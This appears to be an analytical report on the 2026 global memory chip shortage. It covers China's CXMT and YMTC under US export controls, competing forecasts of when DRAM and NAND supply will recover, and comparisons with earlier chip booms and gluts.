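CXMT and YMTC, China's main makers of DRAM and NAND, gained market share during the shortage and earned more than ever. CXMT's growth over the past year probably added 2–5% to the world's DRAM supply, so prices would have been noticeably higher without it. Most of the chips seem to have gone to Chinese customers. Apple tested CXMT memory for devices it sells in China, but US officials and lawmakers urged it not to buy any.

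### CXMT

Zhu Yiming founded CXMT in 2016 in the eastern Chinese city of Hefei. No single shareholder controls the company, but investors linked to the city government own 36.8% of it. At the end of 2025, its three fabs in Hefei and Beijing were making about 240,000 wafers a month, or 12% of world DRAM capacity, which TechInsights estimates at 2.07 million wafers a month.

CXMT's chief executive, Cao Kanyu, said higher capacity and a faster ramp-up at its fabs had contributed to third-quarter growth, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026). If CXMT's capacity is now 25% above its 2025 level, it makes 300,000 wafers a month, or about 14% of the world total. It plans new fabs in Hefei and Shanghai that would each make 100,000 wafers a month, but these will probably take years to reach full output.

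CXMT's share of revenue is smaller than its share of wafers. Counterpoint put its revenue share at 9% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 5% a year earlier but down from 10% in the second quarter, as 박 reported. Lin (2026), in *Research Insight*, gave a lower estimate of 7.67% in July. CXMT would have earned about $24,700 per wafer in the third quarter if it made 240,000 wafers a month, and less than $20,000 if it made 300,000, compared with roughly $31,000 for the whole industry. The likely reasons are older manufacturing processes that fit fewer bits on a wafer, more defective chips and perhaps lower prices.

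CXMT's products look more advanced than its manufacturing. It sells DDR5 and LPDDR5X, and the Chinese state media report *CXMT surging forward in memory race* (孙, 2026) said that a flagship phone was using its LPDDR6, the next generation of phone memory, earlier than almost any other. But a standard such as LPDDR6 mostly determines how a chip communicates, while the manufacturing process determines how many bits fit on each wafer and so how cheaply CXMT can make them. *长鑫科技前三季净利1320.4亿元* (杨, 2026) reported that CXMT has finished testing engineering samples from its sixth-generation process, but volume production usually starts much later.

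### YMTC

YMTC started in Wuhan in 2016. The Chinese government has supported it as part of an effort to make the country less dependent on foreign chips, according to *CXMT 이어 中 YMTC도 IPO 본격화⋯6.8조원 조달 추진* (황, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026, YMTC passed Kioxia to become the third-largest NAND maker by shipments.

NAND makers increase each chip's capacity mainly by stacking more layers of memory cells. YMTC has reached 267 layers, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *YMTC Prepares Shanghai IPO for AI NAND Pivot* (2026). SK hynix began mass production of 321-layer NAND in late 2024, so YMTC is not far behind. YMTC makes the memory cells and the circuits that control them on separate wafers and then bonds them together, a method it calls Xtacking.

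*YMTC targets global NAND lead by 2027* (Wang, 2026) reports that YMTC wants to become the world's largest NAND supplier by the end of 2027. This would be extremely difficult. If Samsung keeps its 24% share of NAND bits and the market grows by 25–30% in 2027, as TrendForce expects, YMTC would have to nearly double its output, and its production lines were already running at almost full capacity in early 2026.

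The company does not seem close to adding to the DRAM supply. It had no share of the DRAM market in the third quarter, and it has said it will use the money from its planned share sale mainly for NAND and storage products.

### Profits and share sales

The table shows how profitable both companies had become. YMTC's figures are for its parent company, CCSH, which gets more than 90% of its revenue from YMTC.

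| | CXMT, January–September 2026 | YMTC's parent, January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 269.0 billion yuan ($40 billion) | 47.0 billion yuan ($7 billion) |
| Net profit | 132.0 billion yuan ($20 billion) | 33.4 billion yuan ($5 billion) |
| Gross margin | 89.5% (third quarter only) | 76.8% |
| Shanghai share sale | raised up to 66.6 billion yuan ($10 billion) | seeking 33 billion yuan ($4.9 billion) |

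CXMT lost 5.3 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025. YMTC was already profitable, and it earned more in the first quarter of 2026 than in all previous years combined, according to DIGITIMES's *YMTC's high-profile IPO masks three long-term hurdles* (2026).

Most of YMTC's revenue growth came from higher prices. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was about three times its quarterly average for 2025, while its average NAND price was 2.7 times as high. It therefore shipped only about 9% more memory than in an average quarter of 2025.

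CXMT originally planned to raise 29.5 billion yuan in its share sale, with 7.5 billion for better production lines, 13 billion for upgrading its DRAM technology and 9 billion for longer-term research. The sale raised more than twice that. The shares opened at nearly six times the offer price when trading began on July 27, and in August CXMT overtook Tencent to become China's most valuable listed company, according to The Next Web's *Chinese memory maker CXMT sues Pentagon to get off US list*.

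The Shanghai exchange accepted the IPO application from YMTC's parent on August 21. Acceptance only starts the exchange's review (Nordqvist, 2026, *YMTC parent seeks 33 billion yuan in Shanghai IPO after profit surge*). YMTC's parent plans to spend 20.8 billion yuan on upgrading production lines and 12.2 billion on research.

Neither company is likely to be short of money, but getting the right machines is harder. CXMT's operations generated 254.8 billion yuan in cash in nine months, nearly four times what the share sale raised.

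### Export controls on machines

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licenses to send American chipmaking equipment to Chinese fabs that make DRAM at 18 nanometers or below, or NAND with 128 or more layers, and it has since tightened the rules. The DRAM maker CXMT and the NAND maker YMTC have still passed those thresholds, probably with a mix of machines they bought earlier, foreign machines the rules still allowed, and Chinese machines.

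Export controls affect DRAM more than NAND. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron print the finest parts of their newest DRAM with ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which ASML can't sell to China. CXMT has to use older machines and print some layers in several passes. Each extra pass takes time, needs more equipment and cleanroom space, and adds another chance of a defect. NAND makers can add layers without printing finer details, so YMTC depends more on machines that deposit thin films and etch very deep holes. American companies are among the main suppliers of those machines.

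CXMT is testing Chinese-made machines for its production lines, according to *CXMT sees tight DRAM supply through 2H26* (Li, 2026). These machines could protect the company from further controls. But testing each one takes months, and a machine that works slightly less well can lower the output of the whole line.

### The cost of making HBM in China

US rules also restrict shipments of foreign HBM to China, so Chinese designers of AI accelerators need a domestic supplier. CXMT has begun limited production of HBM3E and sent samples in October to two of these designers, Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head, according to EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production*. Only 20–30% of CXMT's output works, compared with about 70% of SK hynix's.

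At CXMT's low yields, making HBM displaces a lot of conventional DRAM. The leading makers give up about three gigabytes of DDR5 for each gigabyte of HBM. If that ratio reflects yields like SK hynix's, CXMT gives up about 7–10 gigabytes. The US restrictions on HBM could therefore reduce the supply of conventional DRAM by giving CXMT a reason to move wafers to HBM, which it is not yet good at making.

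The effect was probably small in 2026. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found in late November that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping its own HBM but had not named the manufacturer.

CXMT is also moving further into server memory, and YMTC is shifting from consumer products to enterprise SSDs. Like their foreign rivals, both therefore have less reason to use extra capacity to make chips for phones and PCs.

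### What US law allows

American companies can legally buy standard memory chips from both CXMT and YMTC. US government lists still discourage them from doing so, and the two main lists have different effects:

| List | CXMT | YMTC | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's Entity List | not on it | on it since 2022 | suppliers need a license to send the company American technology |
| Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies | on it | on it | the company can't get defense contracts, but commercial sales are legal |

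The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Shaheen, Banks, Schumer, Colleagues Demand Apple Reject Chinese Military Linked Chips* confirms YMTC's 2022 listing and that both YMTC and CXMT are on the Pentagon list. TechNews reported that the Pentagon updated its list in June 2026 and that it now covers 80 parent companies. CXMT sued in August to be removed, saying the designation had made it lose business.

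The US government had prepared to put CXMT on the Entity List in 2025 but held off, according to a Reuters report cited by TechNews (*DeepSeek、長鑫存儲逃過一劫？*, 2026). By November 12, it had not added any company to the list for more than a year, the longest gap in over a decade (Shepardson, *Trump’s Commerce chief Lutnick criticized over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation*, 2026). On November 23, it added seven firms in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand (日本時事新聞, *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒*, 2026), but CXMT was still not on the list.

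The Entity List restricts what a company can receive, so adding CXMT would mainly limit its access to machines, spare parts and software. It would not in itself make CXMT's chips illegal to buy. In May 2025, Risch and Schumer (2025) asked the government to also restrict foreign-made products that depend on American technology. Either step could reduce CXMT's output and worsen the memory shortage.

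Customers also have a legal reason for caution. From December 2027, a 2022 law will bar U.S. federal agencies from buying electronics that contain either company's chips, so a PC maker would have to keep those chips out of the machines it sells to the government.

### Apple's tests

Apple is the best-documented foreign customer to have considered Chinese memory in 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *Apple wants US approval to buy chips from CXMT* that in June Apple was seeking US approval to buy from CXMT. Apple wanted an assurance that the government would not add CXMT to the Entity List. By July it was testing CXMT's DRAM for devices sold in China, according to Constantin's *Apple starts testing China's CXMT memory chips* (2026). iClarified's *Apple Tests CXMT Memory for iPhones and MacBooks Amid Supply Crunch* (2026) reported that the tests covered both iPhones and MacBooks.

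Apple did not strictly need approval. *Why the US cannot stop Apple buying Chinese memory chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that an American company needs a license to share product information with either Chinese maker, which it would have to do for a custom chip. Sabih Khan, Apple's chief operating officer, said memory involves little customization, so Apple could buy standard parts without sharing anything. An assurance would still have been valuable, because Apple would not want to design a supplier's chips into millions of phones and then see the government cut off that supplier's access to chipmaking machines.

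The political response was almost entirely hostile:

- **July 16:** Two members of the House asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to add CXMT to the Entity List and to stop American companies from putting Chinese memory in AI systems, data centers and critical infrastructure. Their letter appears in House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (2026).
- **July 30:** Senators from both parties told Apple not to use the chips even in products sold only in China, according to Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senators Warn Apple not to Buy Memory from Chinese Companies* (2026).
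- **August 14:** Lutnick said the administration was "not in favor" of Apple buying Chinese memory and that he had told the company so.
- **November 12:** Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, urged Lutnick to bar CXMT from the US market.

The House members argued that every purchase would help pay for Chinese military technology, and that subsidized Chinese memory could destroy other makers' profits. The concern about profits is more convincing for the next glut than for 2026. CXMT is not selling below cost now, with a gross margin of 89.5%, but state investors kept backing it while it was losing money and might do so again when prices fall.

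By early December there was no public sign that Apple had placed an order. The published extract of the House letter mentions other American technology companies that wanted Chinese memory but does not name them. Several computer makers had considered using it early in the year.

An Apple order would mostly have shifted the shortage to other buyers. Suppose a fifth of the 254 million iPhones expected in 2026 went to China, each with 12 gigabytes of DRAM. They would need about 610 million gigabytes, or 13% of what CXMT makes in a year at its third-quarter rate. Apple would then need less from Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, but CXMT would have less for its Chinese customers. Total supply would grow only if the order led CXMT to expand.

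### How much CXMT's growth helped

CXMT's third-quarter revenue was 7.1 times that of a year earlier. Over the same period, conventional DRAM prices rose to 4.2–4.8 times their earlier level, according to TrendForce's figures. If CXMT's prices rose as much, it shipped 50–70% more bits. It shipped only about 30% more if its prices rose to 5.5 times their earlier level, as the benchmark DDR5 chip's did.

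CXMT probably made 5–7% of the world's DRAM bits in 2025, slightly more than its share of revenue, because its rivals also sold expensive HBM. At that share, growth of 30–70% in its output would have added 2–5% to world supply. Supply forecasts probably already included much of that growth, so the 4% shortfall GF Securities estimated in February 2026 would have been larger without it. If a 10% higher price reduces purchases by about 1%, losing 3% of supply would have raised DRAM prices by roughly a third.

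CXMT's growth slowed later in the year. Its revenue rose 19% from the second quarter to the third, while TrendForce expected conventional DRAM prices to rise 13–18%. If CXMT's prices rose by that much, the number of bits it sold grew by only a few percent.

One 100,000-wafer fab would add about 5% to world wafer capacity, but somewhat less to bit capacity, because CXMT fits fewer bits on each wafer. Together, the two new fabs could in theory cover a shortage twice the size of February's. But the shortage may have grown by the time they open, and some of their wafers will probably be used for HBM.

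### Prices and customers

In the third quarter, YMTC sold its memory for about 19% less per bit than the industry average, partly because it sells few server products.

CXMT's prices were probably close to the world level. Its gross margin implies that production cost 10.5% of the selling price, which would be $0.20 per gigabit at Counterpoint's average price of $1.90. If CXMT had charged half that price, its production cost would have been $0.10 per gigabit. That is hard to believe of a company that lost money a year earlier, when the average DRAM price was $0.42 per gigabit.

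Most of the known customers are Chinese. Huawei has used Chinese-made components to gain market share in phones, and BYD puts CXMT's chips in its cars. These companies would otherwise have competed for foreign memory, so buyers elsewhere benefited indirectly. Cao said CXMT had signed long-term agreements with several major customers, which will leave less memory for new buyers.

### Breaking into the world market

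The shortage gave CXMT a good opportunity to expand abroad, and *CXMT's global DRAM push runs into US curbs* (Wang, 2026) describes the company as trying to take it. Foreign companies that would not normally spend months testing a new supplier's chips have a reason to do so when their usual suppliers can't deliver. Once they have approved the chips, they can keep buying them after the shortage ends. CXMT also now has the money to survive a slump, which new DRAM makers have often lacked.

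Export controls and demand in China seem to have limited CXMT's role abroad so far. CXMT can sell everything it makes without taking on the political risk of a large American customer, and American companies face pressure not to buy from it. Its market share fell in the third quarter, when SK hynix's DRAM revenue grew by more than 40%, and Counterpoint thinks it could fall further as rivals sell more HBM4.

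TrendForce expects a NAND surplus in 2027, and Chinese cloud companies cut their SSD orders late in 2026, just as YMTC was moving toward that market. If YMTC keeps adding capacity to catch Samsung, it will probably have to lower its prices or find more customers abroad. Its place on the Entity List does not stop foreign companies from buying its products.

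## Intel's forecast of no relief before 2028

In February 2026 Lip-Bu Tan, Intel's chief executive, said large memory makers had told him to expect no relief until 2028. Ten months later that forecast still looks right for DRAM, which most forecasters expect to stay scarce through 2027, but wrong for NAND, since TrendForce expects NAND prices to start falling in the first quarter of 2027. Both judgments depend on AI companies continuing to spend about as much as they plan to.

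### What Tan said and why Intel cares

Tan was speaking at Cisco's AI Summit on February 3. CRN Asia's *Cisco AI Summit 2026* (2026) reports that he called memory the biggest challenge for many of his customers and said "there's no relief until 2028", because AI uses so much memory. Bass reported that Tan expected Nvidia's Rubin accelerators and their successors to push demand even higher.

The 2028 date came from the memory makers. Tan said he talked to three key companies, two of them very frequently, and that "they" had given him the date. Bass took "they" to mean the two he talked to most. Tan didn't name any of the companies, but Samsung, SK hynix and Micron are the obvious candidates. These companies know their own construction schedules, and most of the fabs they are building will add little before 2028. They also benefit when customers expect a long shortage and sign contracts early.

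Tan had less to gain from exaggerating the shortage, because Intel, like Qualcomm, sells fewer processors when its customers can't get memory or have to raise their prices to pay for it.

On October 29, Tan said customers had recently begun "signaling a PC slowdown" because of memory prices and availability, according to *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand* (Martin, 2026). Intel's PC revenue had fallen 5% from a year earlier, to $8.1 billion, and the company expected it to fall another 20%, or about $1.6 billion, in the fourth quarter. *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record But Falls Short* (Martin, 2026) reported that Intel's data center revenue rose 78% to $7.3 billion, and that the company could have sold more server processors if it had been able to make them. The steep fall in PC shipments across the industry supports Tan's explanation for weak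 PC sales, though it is also a convenient one, since Intel can't be blamed for the memory shortage.

Tan had become more pessimistic by September, when he said the shortage could be worse in 2027 than in 2026 (Fan, 2026, *Intel CEO warns of 2027 memory crunch and tighter CPU supply*). He also said that memory prices had risen five, six or seven times and that the shortage was delaying some projects (황, 2026, *립부 탄 인텔 CEO "내년 메모리 품귀 더 심해진다"*). The price of the benchmark DDR5 chip had risen about five times, and the average for all DRAM about 4.5 times, well below his upper figure of seven.

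### Three meanings of "relief"

Tan did not define relief, and forecasters use the word for at least three different things:

- Prices stop rising.
- Prices fall.
- Everyone can buy the memory they need.

Prices can stop rising while memory is still scarce. If a long-term agreement caps the price below what buyers would pay, the memory maker has to decide who gets the chips. Gerry Chen, chief executive of the Taiwanese module maker Team Group, described a similar problem in November. He said his company had contracts but couldn't get enough volume, so it paid 30–50% more on the spot market, Herbst reported.

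A fall in prices may not help much either. Conventional DRAM costs about four times what it did in late 2025, so a 25% fall would still leave it at about three times that price, and a maker of $100 phones would probably not notice the difference.

Tan was talking about whether customers could get memory at all, so he probably had the third meaning in mind.

### How long others expect the shortage to last

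The table lists the main forecasts by date. Gartner's comes from Masters (2026), *AI Has Rewritten the Semiconductor Memory Cycle*; Silicon Motion's from Han (2026), *Memory shortage to worsen in 2027 as AI inference strains supply*; and ADATA's from James (2026), *Adata chairman says DRAM shortage will last another 10 years*. The forecast by Sigmaintell, a Beijing consultancy, comes from Chiang (2026), *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall*. SK hynix's comes from Nam (2026), *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*; Samsung's from 권; and Counterpoint's from EconoTimes (2026), *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*.

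| Date in 2026 | Forecaster | Forecast | Basis | Interest in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 3 | Lip-Bu Tan, Intel | no relief until 2028 | talks with memory makers | sells fewer PC processors in a shortage |
| February 12 | Yang Yuanqing, Lenovo | at least through 2026 | structural imbalance | buys memory and was raising PC prices |
| February 24 | Gartner | NAND tight through 2027, DRAM through 2030 | AI demand and changes to production lines | sells advice to buyers |
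| July | Wallace Kou, Silicon Motion | worse in 2027, may not ease until second half of 2028 | demand from running AI models | sells SSD controllers |
| July | Simon Chen, ADATA | ten more years for DRAM | confidence in AI demand | sells memory modules and SSDs |
| September | Sigmaintell | much smaller gap in 2027 | new DRAM capacity and changing demand | sells research |
| October | SK hynix | through 2030 | harder manufacturing and slow construction | sells memory |
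| October | Samsung | through 2028 | time needed for new fabs | sells memory |
| November 2 | Gerry Chen, Team Group | no balance before second half of 2028 | AI servers taking most DRAM | sells memory modules and SSDs |
| November 18 | Counterpoint | DRAM prices stable around mid-2027 | not reported | sells research |
| November 25 | TrendForce | DRAM tight in 2027, NAND in surplus | orders and production plans | sells research |

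Some of these forecasts disagree less than they seem to. Gartner wrote that new capacity would not "materially rebalance supply before 2028" but expected DRAM to stay tight through 2030. On this view, supply starts to improve in 2028 and the shortage ends around 2030, so Tan and SK hynix could both be right. Counterpoint was forecasting prices, which could level off in mid-2027 while some buyers still can't get enough memory.

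The longest forecasts come mostly from companies that profit from the shortage. SK hynix had an operating margin of 80% in the third quarter. Team Group's net profit was NT$3.62 billion ($111 million), more than a third of its record revenue of NT$10.14 billion. Simon Chen's ten-year forecast is the least useful in the table because no fab schedule or order book extends that far. The chief executive of Phison, which sells SSDs, expects no relief until 2030 or later.

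The eleven forecasts are also not fully independent, because Tan got his date from memory makers, and module makers hear from the same few suppliers. Only Lenovo's forecast has already come true, but Lenovo predicted only that the shortage would last at least about ten months.

### TrendForce's forecasts for 2027

On November 25 TrendForce lowered its 2027 revenue forecasts to $1,153 billion for DRAM and $419.3 billion for NAND, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). It did so mainly because Chinese cloud companies had cut their orders. Under the new forecasts, DRAM revenue would still be 69% higher than in 2026 and NAND revenue 29% higher.

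The lower DRAM forecast is still far above the $903.3 billion in 2027 DRAM revenue that TrendForce (2026) forecast in May. An earlier estimate, reported by the trade site SemiMedia, was $842.7 billion for DRAM and NAND together, a little over half of the November total. TrendForce has therefore made large errors in this market, mostly by underestimating revenue, and its latest numbers could easily be far off too.

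The next table shows the expected change in contract prices from the previous quarter. The DRAM figures are for conventional DRAM and come from a TrendForce presentation in Seoul on November 18. The NAND figures come from Evertiq.

| Quarter of 2027 | Conventional DRAM | NAND |
|---|---|---|
| First | +5–10% | 0–5% lower |
| Second | +3–8% | falling |
| Third | 0–5% higher | falling, perhaps faster |
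| Fourth | 0–5% higher | falling, perhaps faster |

The four DRAM increases would together raise the price by 8–31% over the year. A week later, TrendForce said prices might be flat in the second half, which is the low end of that range.

Most of the expected growth in DRAM revenue in 2027 comes from price rises that have already happened. TrendForce's forecasts put the price in the fourth quarter of 2026 about 27% above that year's average. If the price stayed at that level, buyers would pay 27% more on average in 2027 than in 2026. If it rose as expected in the first half of 2027 and then stayed flat, the average would be about 43% higher. Selling 20% more bits at that average price would increase revenue by 71%, close to TrendForce's forecast of 69%.

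The same method suggests a large fall in NAND prices. TrendForce expects makers to produce 25–30% more bits in 2027 and earn 29% more revenue, so the average price would be about the same as in 2026. But prices at the end of 2026 are about a quarter above that year's average. If they fall by no more than 5% in the first quarter of 2027, they would have to end the year roughly a third below their level at the end of 2026 for the two years' averages to match. NAND would still cost at least twice as much as in late 2025.

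TrendForce also now expects the NAND market to turn earlier. In July, its *NAND Flash Supply Growth to Outpace Demand in 2027, Easing Supply Constraints* (2026) said the shortage would ease in the second half of 2027. Four months later, it expected prices to fall from the first quarter of 2027. The market had already begun to weaken by then. *NAND prices face pressure as end demand freezes in 4Q26* (Han, 2026) reported that suppliers said early in November that they still had demand but that prices could no longer rise. On November 23, the spot price of a common 512-gigabit NAND chip was $13.79, down 3.2% from the previous count.

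Phone and laptop buyers may not see any benefit in 2027. Device makers are still using some memory they bought at lower prices, and TrendForce expects those stocks to run out during the year. Device prices could then rise even as NAND gets cheaper, and makers are likely to put less storage in each device to limit the increase.

### Could 2027 be worse than 2026?

Kwak Noh-jung, SK hynix's chief executive, said in July that 2027 would be the worst year of the shortage (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). He said it on the day the company's shares began trading on Nasdaq, when he had good reason to sound confident about demand. Team Group's Gerry Chen said in November that the worst period would run through June 2027 and that he saw no downward trend in prices that year.

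*需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports SK hynix's claim that customers want more than twice as much as it can supply. SK hynix was answering a question about HBM, although the headline presents the claim as one about memory demand in general. Requests can also exceed what customers need. If a company needs 90 units of HBM and asks each of the three makers for 60, its requests total 180, twice what it needs.

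SK hynix's growth forecasts from the same earnings call are more useful. The company expected DRAM demand to grow by around 25% in 2027 and NAND demand by a percentage in the high teens. The table compares these with supply forecasts. *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (TrendForce, 2026) estimates that DRAM supply was 1–2% short in 2026. The table starts from that estimate and uses Micron's forecast that industry DRAM shipments will grow by slightly over 20%. For NAND, it uses TrendForce's supply forecast and the 3% gap that GF Securities estimated in February.

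| | DRAM | NAND |
|---|---|---|
| Supply per 100 units of demand, 2026 | 98.5 | 97 |
| Growth in supply | 21% | 27.5% |
| Growth in demand | 25% | 18% |
| Supply per 100 units of demand, 2027 | about 95 | about 105 |

On these numbers, the DRAM gap roughly triples, while NAND goes from a shortage to a surplus of about 5%. The inputs come from different companies and may not measure the same things, so the direction of each change is more reliable than its size. SK hynix sells NAND, so it has no obvious reason to understate demand for it, and its forecast fits TrendForce's surplus better than it fits Gerry Chen's view that no prices will fall.

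Forecasters disagree much less about DRAM. TrendForce said in July that the gap between supply and demand would widen in 2027, because new fabs would not add substantial output until 2028 and server shipments would grow faster than the 17% it expected for 2026. Sigmaintell is the main exception. It expects the gap to narrow significantly as DRAM capacity grows.

Price ceilings may explain why prices could rise more slowly even as the shortage worsens, but they don't protect every buyer. SK hynix had finished negotiating its 2027 HBM prices by late October, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*, and TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost $3–5.50 per gigabit that year. Even the low end is more than 50% above the average for all DRAM in the third quarter of 2026.

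### What happens if AI spending slows

SK hynix expects cloud companies' capital spending to grow by more than 60% in 2027. In August, TrendForce forecast 50%. A fairly small shortfall in orders could end the DRAM shortage. HBM and ordinary server modules make up about half of all DRAM bits, so if buyers ordered 10% less of them than planned, total demand would fall by about 5%, enough to close the gap in the table above.

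The change could be sudden, because companies that no longer feared a shortage would cancel duplicate orders and use up their stockpiled memory, so their purchases would fall by more than their actual needs. Long-term agreements would slow the fall, but they cover only part of the makers' output. North American cloud companies replaced the Chinese companies as buyers late in 2026, but no other group would be large enough to replace the North American companies if they cut their orders.

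Money is one possible limit on AI spending. On November 21 Elon Musk warned that delays in opening data centers could leave the AI industry needing hundreds of billions of dollars in extra working capital. Companies earn nothing from the accelerators and memory they have paid for until the data center has power. SK hynix is more optimistic. It says the electricity capacity cloud companies have secured for 2027 is more than double the 2026 level. For 2028, TrendForce says much depends on US policy after the midterm elections, since several major data center projects still await approval.

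SK hynix is preparing for the possibility that its own forecast is wrong. It is building the shells of its new fabs sooner, but plans to open the cleanrooms in stages and install machines only as demand requires. The 2030 date therefore depends partly on how quickly SK hynix decides to add supply.

TrendForce said in July that a breakthrough in the use of AI agents could increase demand for fast SSDs enough to absorb much of the extra NAND. NAND makers could also cut output to stop prices from falling, as they did in 2023.

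### What would prove Tan wrong

Whether Tan's forecast holds depends on which kind of relief he meant. On TrendForce's November forecasts, relief would come at these times:

| Meaning of relief | DRAM | NAND |
|---|---|---|
| Prices stop rising | perhaps the second half of 2027 | first quarter of 2027 |
| Prices fall | not in 2027 | from the first quarter of 2027 |
| Everyone can buy what they need | 2028 or later | probably during 2027 |

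Tan would be wrong about NAND under all three meanings of relief, but wrong about DRAM only if relief means that prices stop rising. He spoke of memory in general, though the companies he was quoting were probably thinking mainly of DRAM.

If, before the end of 2027, small buyers were getting everything they ordered and spot prices were at or below contract prices, that would be good evidence against Intel's forecast. Suppliers' stocks would also have to recover toward the 13–17 weeks' worth of DRAM they held in late 2024. Falling DRAM contract prices would not be enough, because they could fall just because PC and phone makers had given up on cheap devices.

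Tan said only that there would be no relief before 2028, so he would not strictly be wrong if DRAM were still scarce at the end of that year. But anyone who had counted on normal supply in 2028 would have planned badly, and SK hynix's forecast of 2030 would have been a better guide.

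## Comparison with earlier chip shortages

The 2026 shortage has more in common with the memory booms of the 1990s and 2017–2018 than with the pandemic chip shortage. Both booms ended in a glut, even though people kept buying more computers and phones, with more memory in each. Some analysts and executives think AI will make the next slump much milder, but most of their reasons already applied in 2018. The main new reason is that some customers have promised to pay for memory through 2030 whether or not they need it.

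### The pandemic shortage of 2020–2023

When the pandemic began, carmakers expected sales to collapse and canceled many chip orders. Chipmakers gave the capacity to companies that made PCs, consoles and other electronics for people at home. Car sales then recovered sooner than expected, and the carmakers had to wait behind those companies for chips.

A modern car has more than a thousand chips, and one missing chip can stop a factory from finishing it. Ford parked thousands of unfinished vehicles at a racetrack in Kentucky, and Toyota planned to cut its worldwide production by 40% in September 2021. The shortage had worsened earlier that year, when a winter storm closed chip factories in Texas in February and a fire a month later damaged a plant owned by Renesas, which supplied about 30% of the world's microcontrollers for cars.

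Official chip prices rose fairly little. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, raised its prices by up to about 20%, though brokers charged far more for chips they had in stock. Most customers had to wait. Broadcom's delivery times rose from about 12 weeks in February 2020 to 22 weeks in April 2021.

The shortage cost the car industry an estimated $210 billion in revenue in 2021. But Toyota and General Motors made record profits that year, because they could sell the cars they did build at full price. Chips were still cheap, so carmakers kept most of the extra money that buyers paid, whereas in 2026 most of it goes to the memory makers.

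The pandemic shortage faded gradually as demand for electronics fell and chipmakers added capacity, and it was mostly over in 2023. In February 2021, the research firm IHS Markit had expected it to last only through the third quarter of that year.

Memory had a separate boom during the pandemic. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) describes customers placing two or three orders for the same chips, which left DRAM makers unable to tell how much customers needed. DRAM prices peaked in 2021 and then fell. In mid-2022, when memory was already heading into a glut, the carmaker Stellantis was still stopping French factories because it lacked other chips. One kind of chip can therefore be scarce while another is in surplus, as TrendForce expects for DRAM and NAND in 2027.

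### The 1988 shortage after the US–Japan agreement

In 1986, the United States and Japan agreed that Japanese companies would stop selling chips below cost. The companies responded by making and exporting fewer. The US government had hoped that American firms would return to DRAM, but most stayed out because new factories were expensive and risky. By 1988 there was a severe shortage. Hitachi had employees at seven factories work through their summer vacations. Nintendo delayed a *Zelda* game because it could not get enough memory chips, though these were SRAM, a faster and more expensive type.

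The 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement is a useful precedent for the proposals to put CXMT on the US Entity List. It also targeted foreign makers, and American computer companies ended up paying more for memory.

### The PC boom and the collapse of 1996

Microsoft Windows replaced typed commands with on-screen windows and icons, which needed much more memory. According to Patel and colleagues, the DRAM in an average PC rose from 1–2 megabytes to 4–8 megabytes. Makers had held back on new capacity after a downturn in the late 1980s, so they couldn't meet demand in 1993 and 1994 even with most fabs running at full capacity. An explosion in July 1993 at a Japanese factory that made about 60% of the world's resin for chip packages also set off panic buying.

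Prices rose sharply during the shortage, and the leading makers' gross margins went well above 50%. But most of the revenue growth over the boom came from selling more memory. The DRAM market grew from $7 billion in 1990 to $41 billion in 1995, according to HSBC. If PC shipments doubled over those five years and each PC had four times as much memory, makers shipped about eight times as many bits for PCs. Revenue grew about sixfold, so the average price per bit was probably lower in 1995 than in 1990. In 2026, by contrast, almost all the revenue growth came from higher prices.

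Companies announced plans for about 50 new fabs in 1995 and 1996. Micron was building a $2.5 billion factory in Utah. In November 1995, worried shareholders flooded Micron's phone lines after its shares had fallen 40% in two months (Lango, 2026, *What Micron's 1995 Crash Exposes About AI Stocks Today*). Less than a month later, Micron reported that its quarterly profit had doubled. By August 1996, the price of its main memory chip had fallen 78%. Micron suspended most of the work in Utah and did not make chips there in volume until about a decade later.

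Estimates of the overall price fall vary:

- Patel and colleagues say prices fell by more than 60%.
- UncoverAlpha (2026), in *Every Memory Cycle Ends the Same. Until It Doesn't*, gives 51% in 1996 and a further 65% in 1997, which together make 83%.

The slump hurt memory makers, after PC makers and their customers had paid higher prices during the boom. UncoverAlpha also says the slump contributed to the 1997 financial crisis in South Korea, where chips had made up 13.4% of exports at the height of the boom.

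People kept buying computers during the downturn. Intel's revenue fell only about 9%, according to Lango, while Micron's fell by nearly half. Revenue at Lam Research, which makes chipmaking machines, fell 62%, because memory makers with too much capacity had no reason to buy more machines.

### The boom of 2017–2018

Data centers and phones drove the next comparable boom. Cloud companies bought servers with more DRAM, and phone makers added storage. According to UncoverAlpha, memory makers were also moving capacity to a new kind of NAND with stacked layers, which left less for DRAM. HBM production similarly left less capacity for conventional DRAM in 2025 and 2026.

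DRAM prices rose by about 90%, according to *Memory's $200B Inflection* (Bajarin, 2026). Micron's revenue grew from $12.4 billion in fiscal 2016 to $30.4 billion in fiscal 2018, and its operating margin rose from 1.4% to 49.3%. PC and phone makers had to pay the higher prices, as did retail buyers, for whom DDR4 roughly doubled in price.

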